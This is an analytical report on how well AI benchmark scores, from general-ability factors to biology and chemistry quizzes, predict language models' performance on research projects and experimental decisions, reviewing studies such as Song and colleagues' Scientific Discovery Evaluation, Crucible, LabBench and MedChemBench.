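Time does not explain all of the agreement between benchmarks. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A model's mathematics score therefore predicts its coding score almost as well as it predicts its score on another mathematics test.

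Factor analysis summarises such correlations by looking for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that could have produced them. In the simplest version, a model's score on a benchmark is its general ability multiplied by a weight for that benchmark, plus an error. If two benchmarks have weights of 0.9 and 0.8, and both ability and scores are on a standard scale, the scores will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

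Several groups have applied this or a closely related method to large sets of scores. They include Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*. All of them found one dominant factor:

| Source | Data | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
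| Epoch AI | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about 50% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | a large collection of model answers | almost 70% |
| Kearns | 4,395 open models, 19 reasoning tasks | 72% of shared variation |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% of shared variation |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

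The percentages are not strictly comparable, because two of them leave out variation unique to a single test. Adjusting for release date lowered Krakauer's figure from 90% to 77% and Zhu's from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu's drop is very uncertain, and its interval includes zero. A common factor probably remains even among models of the same age.

Kearns tried to separate this factor from model size. The models had from fewer than 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the tasks ranged from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. After Kearns subtracted the score expected for each model's size, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

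Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which a language model's size influences several hidden abilities. Each ability affects task scores along an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing, and each task has its own error. Using this model, Kearns found three sizeable factors rather than one dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks that need some reasoning or a feel for meaning, and the third on keeping track of many steps.

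These results only partly support Kearns's view that the general factor is a stand-in for model size. A version with the S-shaped curves but without model size produced almost the same three factors, so the curves seem to have split up the dominant factor. All three factors still rose with model size.

Kearns also hid one task at a time and predicted how the best fifth of models would score on it. The new method's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant. Since the hidden tasks were also reasoning puzzles, the result is little evidence of whether the method can predict usefulness in research.

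The cause of the general factor is also unclear. Epoch AI suggests that models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything (a "deep" world), or that the abilities may be separate but improve together because customers want them all and developers work on them all at once (a "contingent" world). Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker factor. Claude models, which are good at working as agents but less good at vision and advanced mathematics, score high on this factor.

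If quiz scores and laboratory usefulness in biology reflect the same ability, the scores would keep predicting usefulness. But if the two only happen to be correlated, a developer could train a model for quizzes alone, and that model's score would no longer predict how useful it is in the laboratory.

### Does a biology score add anything?

Whether a biology score adds anything to general ability is a question of incremental validity, which is how much a score improves predictions that already use other information. A researcher first predicts usefulness from a general ability index:

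usefulness = a + b × general index + error

The researcher then adds the biology score:

usefulness = a + b × general index + c × biology score + error

If the second equation predicts new models better, the biology score is worth having.

A score can correlate strongly with usefulness and still fail this test. Suppose usefulness has a correlation of 0.80 with the general index and 0.75 with the biology score, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.90 with each other. The general index explains 64% of the variation in usefulness, and adding the biology score raises this to 64.5%. A study would need nearly 300 models to distinguish that increase from zero. If the biology score's correlation with usefulness were 0.85 instead, adding it would raise the figure to 73%.

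Zhu ran a similar test on four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work. Release date and model size explained 46% of the variation in their scores, and a simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77%. Replacing the average with three factors raised this to 81%, although the average did better under a different family of statistical methods. The four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. A biology score would therefore have to improve on a simple average of other benchmarks, which is already a strong baseline. However, Zhu was predicting benchmark scores, and general ability may explain less of what happens in a laboratory.

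The commonsense study by Gevers and Daelemans shows how hard it is to get a clear answer with 23 models. After they controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests, no correlation between commonsense scores and performance on practical tasks remained statistically significant. But in a second analysis, they trained a predictor on five model families and tested it on a sixth. Adding commonsense scores improved its predictions considerably on two of the eight tasks. On one, which tests whether models can follow what a person wrongly believes, the share of variation explained rose from below zero (worse than guessing the average) to 48%.

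They also tested whether repairing a benchmark makes it a better predictor. The repaired versions of three benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals had, and none of the four repaired versions predicted performance on the practical tasks better overall. Correcting an answer key is still worthwhile, but it does not guarantee better predictions.

A specialised score sometimes does add information. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) tested whether 29 models' scores on translated benchmarks help predict their scores on tests originally written in another language. Adding the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation in scores on one test (interval 3.8% to 25.3%), but added nothing significant for another, a test of facts about Sweden.

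The choice of baseline also matters. *RehearsalBench* compared its ranking of models with two simple alternatives. Ranking the models by price put 67% of pairs in the right order, and a public leaderboard based on users' votes got 60% right, compared with 50% expected by chance. The benchmark did better than both, but these are fairly weak baselines. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, would be a stronger one. A biology study should first remove any biology tests from such an index, because otherwise the baseline would already contain part of the score under test.

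### Lower scores do not mean worse predictions

Models often score much lower on realistic research tasks than on quizzes, and readers may conclude that the quizzes don't predict research ability. But a lower average only shows that the realistic test is harder. These invented scores separate the two issues:

| Model | Quiz | Research test 1 | Research test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 76% |
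| B | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| C | 80% | 25% | 70% |
| D | 75% | 16% | 85% |
| E | 70% | 11% | 79% |
| Average | 80% | 25% | 80% |

Models average 55 points lower on the first research test than on the quiz, but both rank the models identically and their scores correlate at 0.997. On the second research test, the average is the same as on the quiz, but the correlation with quiz scores is about zero. The quiz therefore predicts how models compare on the first research test but not on the second, despite the large gap in averages on the first.

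*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for separating a benchmark's difficulty from a model's ability. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, and a model's expected score depends on how far its ability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty. If expected scores follow a simple S-shaped curve, two models might score 88% and 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% and 12% on a hard one. Both scores fall by 61 points, but the better model still scores higher.

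A gap in averages still matters for deciding how far to trust a model. If model A completes only 40% of research tasks, a laboratory has to check its work closely. And if a research test is so hard that every model scores between 0 and 2%, the differences between models are mostly due to chance, so the quiz will appear to predict nothing, even if it would have predicted success on slightly easier research tasks.

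## Question scores compared with results on research projects

Few researchers have tested the same models both on questions and on the research projects behind those questions. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) did so across four sciences in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, and concluded that question scores only partly predict how well a model does on a project. They are probably right, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears. Studies from 2026 suggest that how well question scores predict project results depends heavily on the kind of project.

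### Questions drawn from projects

Song and colleagues call their test the Scientific Discovery Evaluation. Panels of experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics each listed about ten "scenarios", or recurring tasks in their own research, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum. They wrote questions for each scenario or generated them from public datasets. The test has 1,125 questions in 43 scenarios: 200 on biology, 276 on chemistry, 486 on materials and 163 on physics. A program can mark all the answers against a key.

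The questions are closer to a scientist's daily work than those in GPQA, although the experts adapted some of the chemistry questions from similar tests. In one biology question, the model must pick which of 34 neighbouring genes most likely influences a given trait. In another, it must choose the best and second-best of six ways to get gene-editing tools into T cells, a type of immune cell. But half of the ten biology scenarios are about small molecules, such as whether a compound satisfies a rule of thumb for drugs taken by mouth, so the biology score partly measures medicinal chemistry.

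The panels also set up eight projects and linked each one to three scenarios. In most of the projects, the model works in a loop:

1. The model proposes candidates, such as molecules or genes.
2. An oracle, which is a program or dataset that stands in for an experiment, returns a result for each candidate.
3. The software keeps the best candidates and shows them to the model with their results.
4. The model proposes new candidates, and the loop repeats until progress stops or the budget runs out.

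In the gene-editing project, for example, the model chose 128 genes to disturb in human T cells. The oracle looked up how the cells' output of interferon-gamma, an immune signal, had changed when scientists disturbed those genes in a past experiment. The model then chose the next 128 genes, and the process ran for five rounds in all.

### Results on the questions

Song and colleagues gave the questions to ten models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in biology (0.71), Claude Sonnet 4.5 in chemistry (0.60), and GPT-5 in materials (0.75) and physics (0.60). GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, so the new questions were harder.

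Scores varied far more between scenarios than between the sciences. GPT-5 answered 85% of the questions on retrosynthesis (planning how to make a molecule) correctly but scored 0.23 on working out structures from nuclear magnetic resonance spectra. A chemist who relied on its chemistry average of 0.60 would have misjudged how well it did either task. The average also gives every scenario equal weight, so five questions on infrared spectra count as much as 58 on molecular properties.

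Song and colleagues compared the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek and found that they tended to struggle with the same problems. In chemistry and physics, the scenario scores of any two of these models had a correlation above 0.8. The models often gave the same wrong answer to the hardest questions, so a laboratory that takes a majority vote among several models may gain little on difficult problems. One exception was GPT-5-pro, a version of GPT-5 that cost twelve times as much to run, which correctly answered nine of 86 especially hard questions that all the other models got wrong.

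### Where questions and projects agreed

The projects cost much more to run than the questions, so only four models were tested on all eight, including GPT-5-chat, a version of GPT-5 that answers without lengthy reasoning. The table shows the six projects for which Song and colleagues give figures for all four models. The molecule optimisation figures cover only one of three tasks.

| Project and measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5-chat | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
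|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing: hits found in five rounds | 83 | 50 | 83 | 74 |
| Molecule optimisation: search score, 0 to 1 | 0.695 | 0.717 | 0.865 | 0.749 |
| Retrosynthesis: routes found for 100 molecules | 53 | 49 | 53 | 42 |
| Metal complexes: searches out of five that found the optimum | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Crystals: share that were stable, unique and new | 55.3% | 44.4% | 39.0% | 48.3% |
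| Equations: share accurate under new conditions | 51.7% | 34.5% | 48.3% | 51.7% |

Song and colleagues count gene editing, protein design and molecule optimisation among the projects where good question scores went with good results. Gene editing fits this best, since the leading models found 83 hits each, but the ranking depends on the measure. GPT-5-chat found only 50 hits, largely because many of the genes it named were invalid and were excluded before testing. Of its genes that counted as tested, 14.7% were hits, compared with 12.7% to 14.1% for the other three models. GPT-5-chat might therefore suit a laboratory that pays for each gene tested as well as the other models would, but not one that can run only five rounds.

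In protein design, the models combined and mutated sequences over eight rounds. DeepSeek-R1's best sequences scored 0.871 on average across five tasks, GPT-5-chat's 0.858 and GPT-5's 0.856. A simple evolutionary program that made random changes scored 0.751. The models' advantage was largest on an artificial task in which a formula assigned the scores. On GB1, a protein whose variants scientists have measured in the laboratory, the gains were small and mixed, partly because the simple program already did well.

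Molecule optimisation is a doubtful example of question scores agreeing with project results. The models searched for molecules that would block JNK3 and GSK3β, two enzymes studied as drug targets, and scored higher if they found good candidates early. Song and colleagues say GPT-5 did well on both the questions and the project, but it had the lowest search score of the five language models on both enzymes, behind even the older GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on both enzymes but came last on a third task, based on the diabetes drug sitagliptin, where even a standard genetic algorithm did slightly better.

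### Where they came apart

Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a target molecule to ingredients that a chemist can buy. A typical question asks which of four ways to take the molecule apart is a poor choice. In the project, the model had to write a whole route, in which every reaction matched one in a database and every ingredient was in a supplier's catalogue. It had 100 attempts per target.

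Among the language models, GPT-4o did best, finding synthesis routes for 60 of 100 target molecules. Its successor, GPT-5, found routes for 53, despite scoring high on the retrosynthesis questions. Conventional planning programs solved between 26 and 83, so the language models were about average but well behind the best software.

Many of the errors in the logs were record-keeping mistakes. GPT-5 wrote longer routes than GPT-4o, with 3.7 steps per attempt compared with 2.7. After applying a reaction, it wrote an invalid molecule in 22% of steps, compared with 16% for GPT-4o and 42% for GPT-5-chat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely made this mistake but often gave the wrong list of molecules still to be made. Multiple-choice questions about reactions don't test whether a model can keep these records. Most models also proposed reactions that were missing from the database in more than half of their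 steps.

The metal-complex project had the opposite result. None of the models did well on the related questions, such as those on the charge and electron arrangement of the metal atom. The task was to find the palladium complex with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons. The models chose the ligands (the groups attached to the metal) from a list of 50, which gave 1.37 million possible complexes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 all found the best one within 100 proposals from each of five random starting sets, after trying fewer than one in 10,000 of the candidates.

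### Why the two can differ

Song and colleagues suggest that in a search, a rough idea of which changes will help matters more than exact facts. A model that cannot calculate a complex's polarisability may still identify ligands that raise it and propose more of them. The oracle removes the bad proposals, so mistakes do little harm. For example, if one proposal in 20 is an improvement, 50 independent proposals have a 92% chance of including at least one.

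A single invalid step can ruin a synthesis route. If each step is valid 90% of the time, a four-step route is valid only 66% of the time, and at 80% per step, only 41%. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of chemistry agents, describes a similar build-up of errors as agents specify a task, carry it out and repair what went wrong. Because a question score is an average over separate answers, it may overstate a model's value in a long chain of steps like these. It may also understate the model's value in a search, where the best proposal matters more than the average one.

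A simpler explanation for the metal-complex result is that the questions and the project tested different things. Knowing a metal's charge only helps a little in finding the most polarisable complex. Larger molecules tend to be more polarisable, so a model might do well by choosing large ligands. Other scenarios and projects are even less closely related. Song and colleagues matched protein design with questions on where proteins sit in a cell, how to deliver gene-editing tools and which molecules have similar properties. Even a perfect score on those questions would be little evidence that a model can predict which mutation improves a protein.

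### How far the conclusion holds

The exceptions mostly concern average scores rather than rankings. All the models did badly on the metal-complex questions and three of them did well on the project, but the models that answered the questions better could still have been better at the project's search task. Song and colleagues do not report a correlation between question and project scores, and four models would have been too few to estimate one.

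GPT-4o's win in retrosynthesis bears on how the models rank, but its seven-point lead over GPT-5 may be due to chance. Song and colleagues ran the test once, and the margin of error for the difference is about 14 points each way. Comparing the two models on each target could give a more precise estimate. The models also ran at different randomness settings, because GPT-5 accepts only one, which is higher than the one used for GPT-4o. The question scores are uncertain too, because only ten questions covered the properties of metal complexes and eight covered their redox potentials.

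Question scores may separate weaker models from stronger ones, even if they can't identify the best of the strong ones. GPT-5-chat was third or last of the four models on every project in the table. It was also the only one that did not reason at length before answering, and Song and colleagues found that reasoning raised question scores in all four sciences. Protein design was an exception to this pattern, as GPT-5-chat came second.

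Song and colleagues also used only one search strategy and one set of instructions for each project, so a laboratory with different software could see a different ranking. For example, GPT-5 often proposed the same molecule twice, and it might have ranked higher if the software had blocked duplicates.

Another problem is that the oracles for the molecules, crystals and metal complexes were computer programs, and nobody made any of the winning candidates. A model can score well with such a program by exploiting its errors, and a real molecule may fail for reasons the program leaves out. The gene-editing project and two of the protein tasks used laboratory measurements from earlier studies instead.

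Some models may also succeed by remembering known molecules. *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?* (2026) notes that several agent systems tell the model what the target is or ask it to look for an existing drug. One is MolLEO, whose procedure Song and colleagues followed for molecule optimisation. The paper recommends testing agents separately when they know the target and when they have only the scores. If recall explains part of the success, a knowledge quiz could predict the result of a simulated project but not the result on a new target, where the model has nothing to remember.

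All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no published rerun of the eight projects with newer ones. But no model was best at everything in similar tests either. *SciDesignBench* (2026) compared seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 520 design tasks scored by simulators, and no developer's models led throughout.

### Other studies that scored both

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent test in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They built simulated and real laboratory tasks in eight areas, such as identifying unknown metal ions in a solution. For each area, they also wrote questions on the facts the tasks require and 20 to 25 questions on the reasoning involved. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b answered the questions, then attempted the tasks as agents in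 more than 25,000 runs.

Ability on the reasoning questions accounted for 41.4% of the variation in task success that the statistical model explained. The software around the language model, which passes on its instructions and tool calls, accounted for 1.5%. These results appear to strongly support using question scores to predict task success, provided the questions test reasoning and closely match the task.

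But with only three models, the analysis can barely separate reasoning ability from other differences between them. Anything else that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better than GPT-4o, such as more practice with tools, would count as reasoning ability. The analysis also let the effect of ability differ for each area and difficulty level, so it had only three language models from which to estimate each effect. The 41.4% is a share of the explained variation and does not measure how well the questions would predict a fourth model's success.

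Project scores can also mislead. Ríos-García and colleagues found that in 68% of the runs whose reasoning they analysed, the agent obtained a piece of evidence and then ignored it. An agent that does this can still reach the right answer, but its success is a poor guide to how it would handle a new problem.

*Evaluating the Progression of Large Language Model Capabilities for Small-Molecule Drug Design* (Chennakesavalu, Shmilovich and colleagues, 2026), a study from the drug company Genentech, compared an earlier and a later model from each of three families. The models first did short chemistry tasks, such as predicting a molecule's properties. They then had 20 turns to improve a molecule that binds to a protein, with a program estimating the fit after each turn. The researchers hid the protein's name to make it harder to succeed by recalling known drugs. The later model did better in the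 20-turn search in all three families. It usually did better on the short tasks too, although GPT-5.2's results on them were mixed compared with GPT-5's.

One of the three pairs is effectively an experiment on the link between short-task and long-task performance. Chennakesavalu and colleagues started with Qwen3-30B, a small open model that could hardly improve the starting molecule, and trained it only on short tasks. The resulting model, Aspen, was competitive with the leading commercial models in the 20-turn search. Getting better at short tasks can therefore make a model better at a longer one. The effect may depend on the choice of training tasks, since most of the training examples involved finding molecules that met several requirements at once, which is close to what the search involved.

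Other chemistry skills seem to have mattered much less. Aspen correctly converted chemical names into structures, and structures into names, only about 2% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 55% and 40% of the time, respectively. A test of such conversions would have badly underrated Aspen as a designer of molecules. However, the researchers call the fit estimate a weak proxy for a drug's potency, so these results don't show that Aspen's molecules would work.

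The largest comparison covers 14 models. In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,078 chemistry tasks, first with 75 specialist software tools and then without any. The scores without tools are the closest to quiz scores, because the models had to answer from what they knew. Across the 14 models, the two sets of published scores correlate at 0.82 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.94). A model's score without tools is therefore a fairly good guide to its score with them, at least on the same tasks with the same marking.

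For the tasks that most resemble running experiments, the correlation with overall score disappears (−0.03). In these tasks, the agent repeatedly chose conditions for a chemical reaction and received the yield that chemists had measured for them, until it had used the allowed number of experiments. Ling-3.0-Flash was twelfth of the 14 models overall but first on these tasks, while the overall leader, GLM-5.3, was eleventh. Without gpt-oss-20b, which did badly both overall and on these tasks, the correlation is −0.66, meaning that models with higher overall scores tended to be worse at choosing experiments.

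Liu and colleagues trace part of this reversed ranking to the Suzuki coupling, a reaction that joins two carbon fragments using a metal catalyst. The three best models overall began with XPhos or SPhos, two modern ligands that chemists often choose for difficult couplings. But in most of these tasks, the best average yields came from triphenylphosphine, an older and simpler ligand that those models rarely tried. Their knowledge of chemistry may have led them to choose ligands that usually work, and they did not explore enough to find the better one. The study uses real measurements and more models than Song and colleagues had, but it covers only 50 tasks, and a single ligand may account for much of the reversed ranking.

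## From recalling facts to judging experiments

In the Suzuki coupling tasks, the models with the best overall chemistry scores were among the worst at choosing the next experiment. Several tests from 2026 measure this kind of judgement separately from knowledge, and they show that a model can be very good at some parts of a research decision and poor at others.

### What goes into a decision

Suppose a new compound kills leukaemia cells in a dish, and a team suspects that it works by blocking an enzyme, here called K. Deciding what to do next involves at least five operations:

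| Operation | Question for the team |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | What does K normally do in a blood cell? |
| Reading a result | Do the treated cells contain less of K's product? |
| Weighing evidence | The product fell in one of two runs. How much does that support the theory? |
| Predicting a result | Will the compound still kill cells that lack K? |
| Choosing an experiment | Should the team remove K from the cells first, or test the compound on 50 other enzymes? |

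Knowledge benchmarks mostly test recall. OpenAI introduced a test of reading raw laboratory data in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The other three operations are harder to test because they concern results the team doesn't have yet, so test makers usually take a finished project, show the model only what the researchers knew at a given point in it, and use what happened next as the answer key.

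### Twenty decisions from laboratory records

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) applied this method to 20 decisions in drug discovery and genomics. Their company, Gamow Labs, took the decisions from real laboratory records that are unlikely to be on the internet. In each Gamow LabBench task, an agent gets the records that existed at the time of the decision and has to commit to a next step. The company grades the answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, 406 in all, based on what the laboratory decided.

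GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three agents scored between 18.4% and 29.6%. Each agent tried each task only once, and the 95% intervals for the two leaders are about 15 points wide, so the test cannot establish which is better. Astra was faster, with a median of 5 minutes per task compared with 35 for Opus.

The pass rate depended heavily on what a criterion required:

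| Requirement | Pass rate across the five agents | Share of criteria that no agent passed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what something is | 47% | 32% |
| Reconstruct or explain | 38% | 37% |
| Qualify a claim | 33% | 39% |
| Integrate evidence | 31% | 38% |
| Quantify or read out | 30% | 46% |
| Choose, commit or rank | 21% | 64% |

Thirteen criteria concerned which experiment should come first, and no agent passed any of them.

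Grouping the same criteria by skill shows that much of the agents' difficulty was with experiment design. GPT-6 Astra passed 52% of the 23 criteria on a task's core decision, above its overall score. On the 70 criteria about experiment design, it passed 3% and Opus passed 9%. Excluding those 70, both agents passed nearly half of the criteria. The agents can therefore reach many of the laboratory's conclusions, but they rarely propose the same experiments.

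The overall level of the scores means less than these differences, because Gamow Labs reworked any task that a model passed too easily, which was bound to make the test hard. The reworking could also have widened the gap between identifying and choosing, if it mostly made the choices harder. The 13 criteria also amount to fewer than 13 independent data points, because agents tend to pass or fail criteria from the same task together. For example, an agent that picks the wrong first experiment will usually also fail the criteria on why that experiment comes first and what its result would mean.

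### Do the hints reveal knowledge or supply the answer?

If every agent fails a test, the test's criteria may be unreasonable. To check this, Reilly and colleagues selected five core decisions that no agent had got right, added one sentence to each task and reran GPT-6 Astra. It got all five right, and its average score on those tasks rose from about 33% to 64%.

In one task, four compounds killed cells, and one of them strongly switched on NF-κB, a protein that controls many genes involved in stress and inflammation. Nobody had tested whether activating NF-κB caused the cells to die. Four of the five agents proposed the right test but ranked it second. Adding the sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander" raised the number of criteria Astra met from 4 to 15 out of 20.

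In another task, the agents had to choose between two conditions for cutting DNA into short pieces with an enzyme before sequencing, based on plots of the fragment sizes. All five picked the condition with the larger main peak, at 238 DNA letters, although its plot also showed many long pieces that the enzyme had failed to cut. The laboratory had picked the other condition, which had a peak at 210 and few long pieces. After a hint to judge the whole size distribution, Astra agreed with the laboratory, but its score on the task rose only from 35% to 40%, so the better decision did little to improve the rest of its answer.

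Because the hints add no biology, Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably recall it. That seems right about the biology. Chance is also unlikely to explain the five correct decisions, even though Astra had only one attempt per hint. If each decision had a 30% chance of being right on a second try without a hint, all five would be right about once in 400 times.

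But the hints supply part of the judgement. An agent that ranks the right test second needs only a reason to move it up one place, and the sentence about causes and bystanders provides one. The sentence about fragment sizes shows the agent where to look. A scientist who can write such a hint has already noticed what matters in the data, which may be the hardest part of the decision, so the agent's corrected answer is of limited use to them.

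One of the two hints would also apply more widely than the other. Any laboratory could put "prefer experiments that separate causes from bystanders" into an agent's standing instructions without knowing the answer to a particular problem. If that improved decisions across many new tasks, the knowledge would be readily available. A good experiment would give agents the same general advice on all 20 tasks, compare the results with those from irrelevant advice of the same length, and repeat each run several times. The five hinted runs are too few, and their hints too closely fitted to the tasks, to show how much general advice would help.

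### Is the laboratory's choice the right answer?

The answer key is also valid only if the laboratory chose well. Scientists often pick an experiment because the cells are already growing, a colleague knows the method or the budget is running out. An agent that is given only the scientific records can't know these reasons, so it may fail a criterion because it proposed a different experiment that is just as informative. The laboratory didn't run that experiment, so no one can look up what it would have shown.

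Biologists checked every task, which should have removed the worst cases, and some choices are easy to defend. For example, a sample full of uncut DNA is worse for sequencing in any laboratory. Which of two sensible experiments to run first is more a matter of opinion. Giving the same records to several independent biologists would show how much the answers depend on opinion. An agent's 21% would be a serious weakness if the biologists agreed with the laboratory on 90% of the choices, but if they agreed on only 40%, much of the gap would be due to the answer key. Reilly and colleagues say that only human experts reliably pick the most informative experiment, but their announcement gives no scores for experts on the 20 tasks.

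Gamow Labs also has a commercial interest in the result. It offers to produce tasks like these for AI developers, who have more reason to buy them if current models do badly. The results may still be correct, but the company wrote the tasks, graded the answers and keeps the tasks private. Outsiders would need to see the 182 criteria that no agent passed to judge how many are fair.

Other tests point in the same direction. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind passed 71.1% of the benchmark's few scientific communication tasks but only 30.7% of its design and prediction tasks. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Small-Molecule Preclinical Pharmacology*, accuracy ranged from 55% on tasks about how cells respond to drugs to 27% on screening and deciding which hits to pursue.

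### An 84.5% that is mostly about something else

MedChemBench shows how an overall score can hide this kind of weakness. OpenAI released it on 20 November 2026 with *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*. It has 99 problems in medicinal chemistry, the work of designing and improving drug compounds. OpenAI made them from 117 recent papers and patents. Each problem gives the drug target, the research team's goal, the compounds so far and some of the results, but leaves out what the team found next.

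One problem is about compounds that block PRMT5, a protein studied in cancer research. The model has to predict how strongly three related compounds block the protein inside cells, how easily they cross cell membranes and how fast liver enzymes break them down. In the results, which are hidden from the model, compound 23 worked at a lower concentration, but compound 24 crossed membranes more easily and was broken down more slowly. A prediction based only on potency would miss why a chemist might prefer compound 24.

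GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, earned 84.5% of the available credit. A reader might take this to mean that it makes the right call about five times in six. The most detailed account of the scoring, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、創薬化学でAIを試す評価基準「MedChemBench」公表 最新モデルは84.5％* (2026), shows why that would be a mistake. It gives the scores on each part for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which earned 83.3% overall:

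| Part of the answer | Share of the credit | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the right molecular structure | 37.5% | 95.4% |
| Explaining the evidence | 35.8% | 91.1% |
| Ranking and choosing compounds | 17.5% | 50.4% |
| Predicting numbers and categories | 8.9% | 47.0% |

Of the 99 problems, 48 are about which molecule to take forward. Even on those, the choice earns only part of the credit, because the answer must also include correct structures and explanations. A model that got every choice and prediction wrong would still score more than 73% if its structures and explanations were perfect.

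The structures also account for most of the differences between models' total scores. OpenAI tested 11 of its own models, ten times on each problem. At the same reasoning setting, their scores for structures ranged from 12.4% to 95.4%, which made a difference of about 31 points in the total score. Their scores for choosing compounds ranged only from 43.6% to 52.8%, which made a difference of less than 2 points. Picking a model by its total score therefore mostly means picking the one that draws molecules best. GPT-6 Astra had the highest total, but at least one other model scored higher on choosing compounds.

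Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score for structures doubled from 47.3% to 95.4%, but all 11 models score within ten points of each other on choosing between compounds. OpenAI's improvement on structures did not carry over to these choices, which is stronger evidence for separate skills than the low score on choices alone. The low score could just mean that the choices are harder.

Correct structures do matter. 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026) describes a problem in which the model had to join two parts to a central piece while keeping a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra managed this in all ten attempts, but GPT-5.6 Sol built a ring of 15 atoms and GPT-5.6 Luna produced two separate fragments. Any advice based on those two structures would have been about the wrong molecule. However, the models had to work without tools, and in practice chemistry software can do much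 of this job.

A score of about 50% for choices and predictions is hard to interpret. A numerical prediction that is double or half the measured value earns half credit, so a model that was always off by a factor of two would score 50%. Repeat measurements of a compound's potency often differ by nearly that much. For choices, half credit could be no better than guessing if there are two compounds, but quite good if there are ten. OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that the grading still needs to be compared with the judgement of independent medicinal chemists, partly because a valid design that differs from the published one may lose marks.

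OpenAI also cautions in its announcement that the results "do not establish whether models can discover new drugs or improve laboratory decisions" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery*). The models had one attempt at each answer, without feedback or new experiments, and may have seen some of the source papers in training. OpenAI considers the test close to saturation in its present form and plans harder versions. Most of the remaining room for improvement is in choosing and predicting, so giving those parts more weight would be one way to make the test harder.

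### Scoring a forecast

One possible reason for poor choices is that models misjudge how likely a hypothesis is to be true. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this with EDB-Bio, a set of 96,000 episodes built from published data. Each episode contains a hypothesis, such as "drug D lowers the activity of gene G in cell line C", and up to 16 results from related experiments. The model estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The episodes cover how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits.

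Igoe and colleagues scored these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome θ (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if it is false):

Brier score = average of (p − θ)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the hypothesis is true and 0.64 if it is false. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 100% and 0.25 for 50%.

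A model can rank hypotheses well and still get a bad Brier score. In this invented example, two hypotheses are true and two are false:

| Hypothesis | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | true | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | false | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | false | 5% | 10% |
| Brier score | | 0.286 | 0.025 |

Both models rank the true hypotheses above the false ones, so they are equally good for a laboratory that only wants its ideas in order of promise. But model A is poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often the hypotheses turn out to be true. Its probabilities are far too low, and its Brier score is worse than if it had assigned 50% to every hypothesis. Model A would be a very poor choice for a laboratory that drops every idea below 40%, because the laboratory would discard true hypotheses.

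The leading models in the study resembled model A but were less extreme. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, mainly because the probabilities they gave were too low.

The test's design may be partly responsible for this. Igoe and colleagues made exactly half of the hypotheses true, whereas most hypotheses of the form "this drug affects this gene" are false. It is therefore reasonable for a model to start from a low probability, even if it scores badly here. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse. A simple rescaling of the probabilities afterwards fixed most of the calibration problem, but it requires a set of hypotheses already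 known to be true or false.

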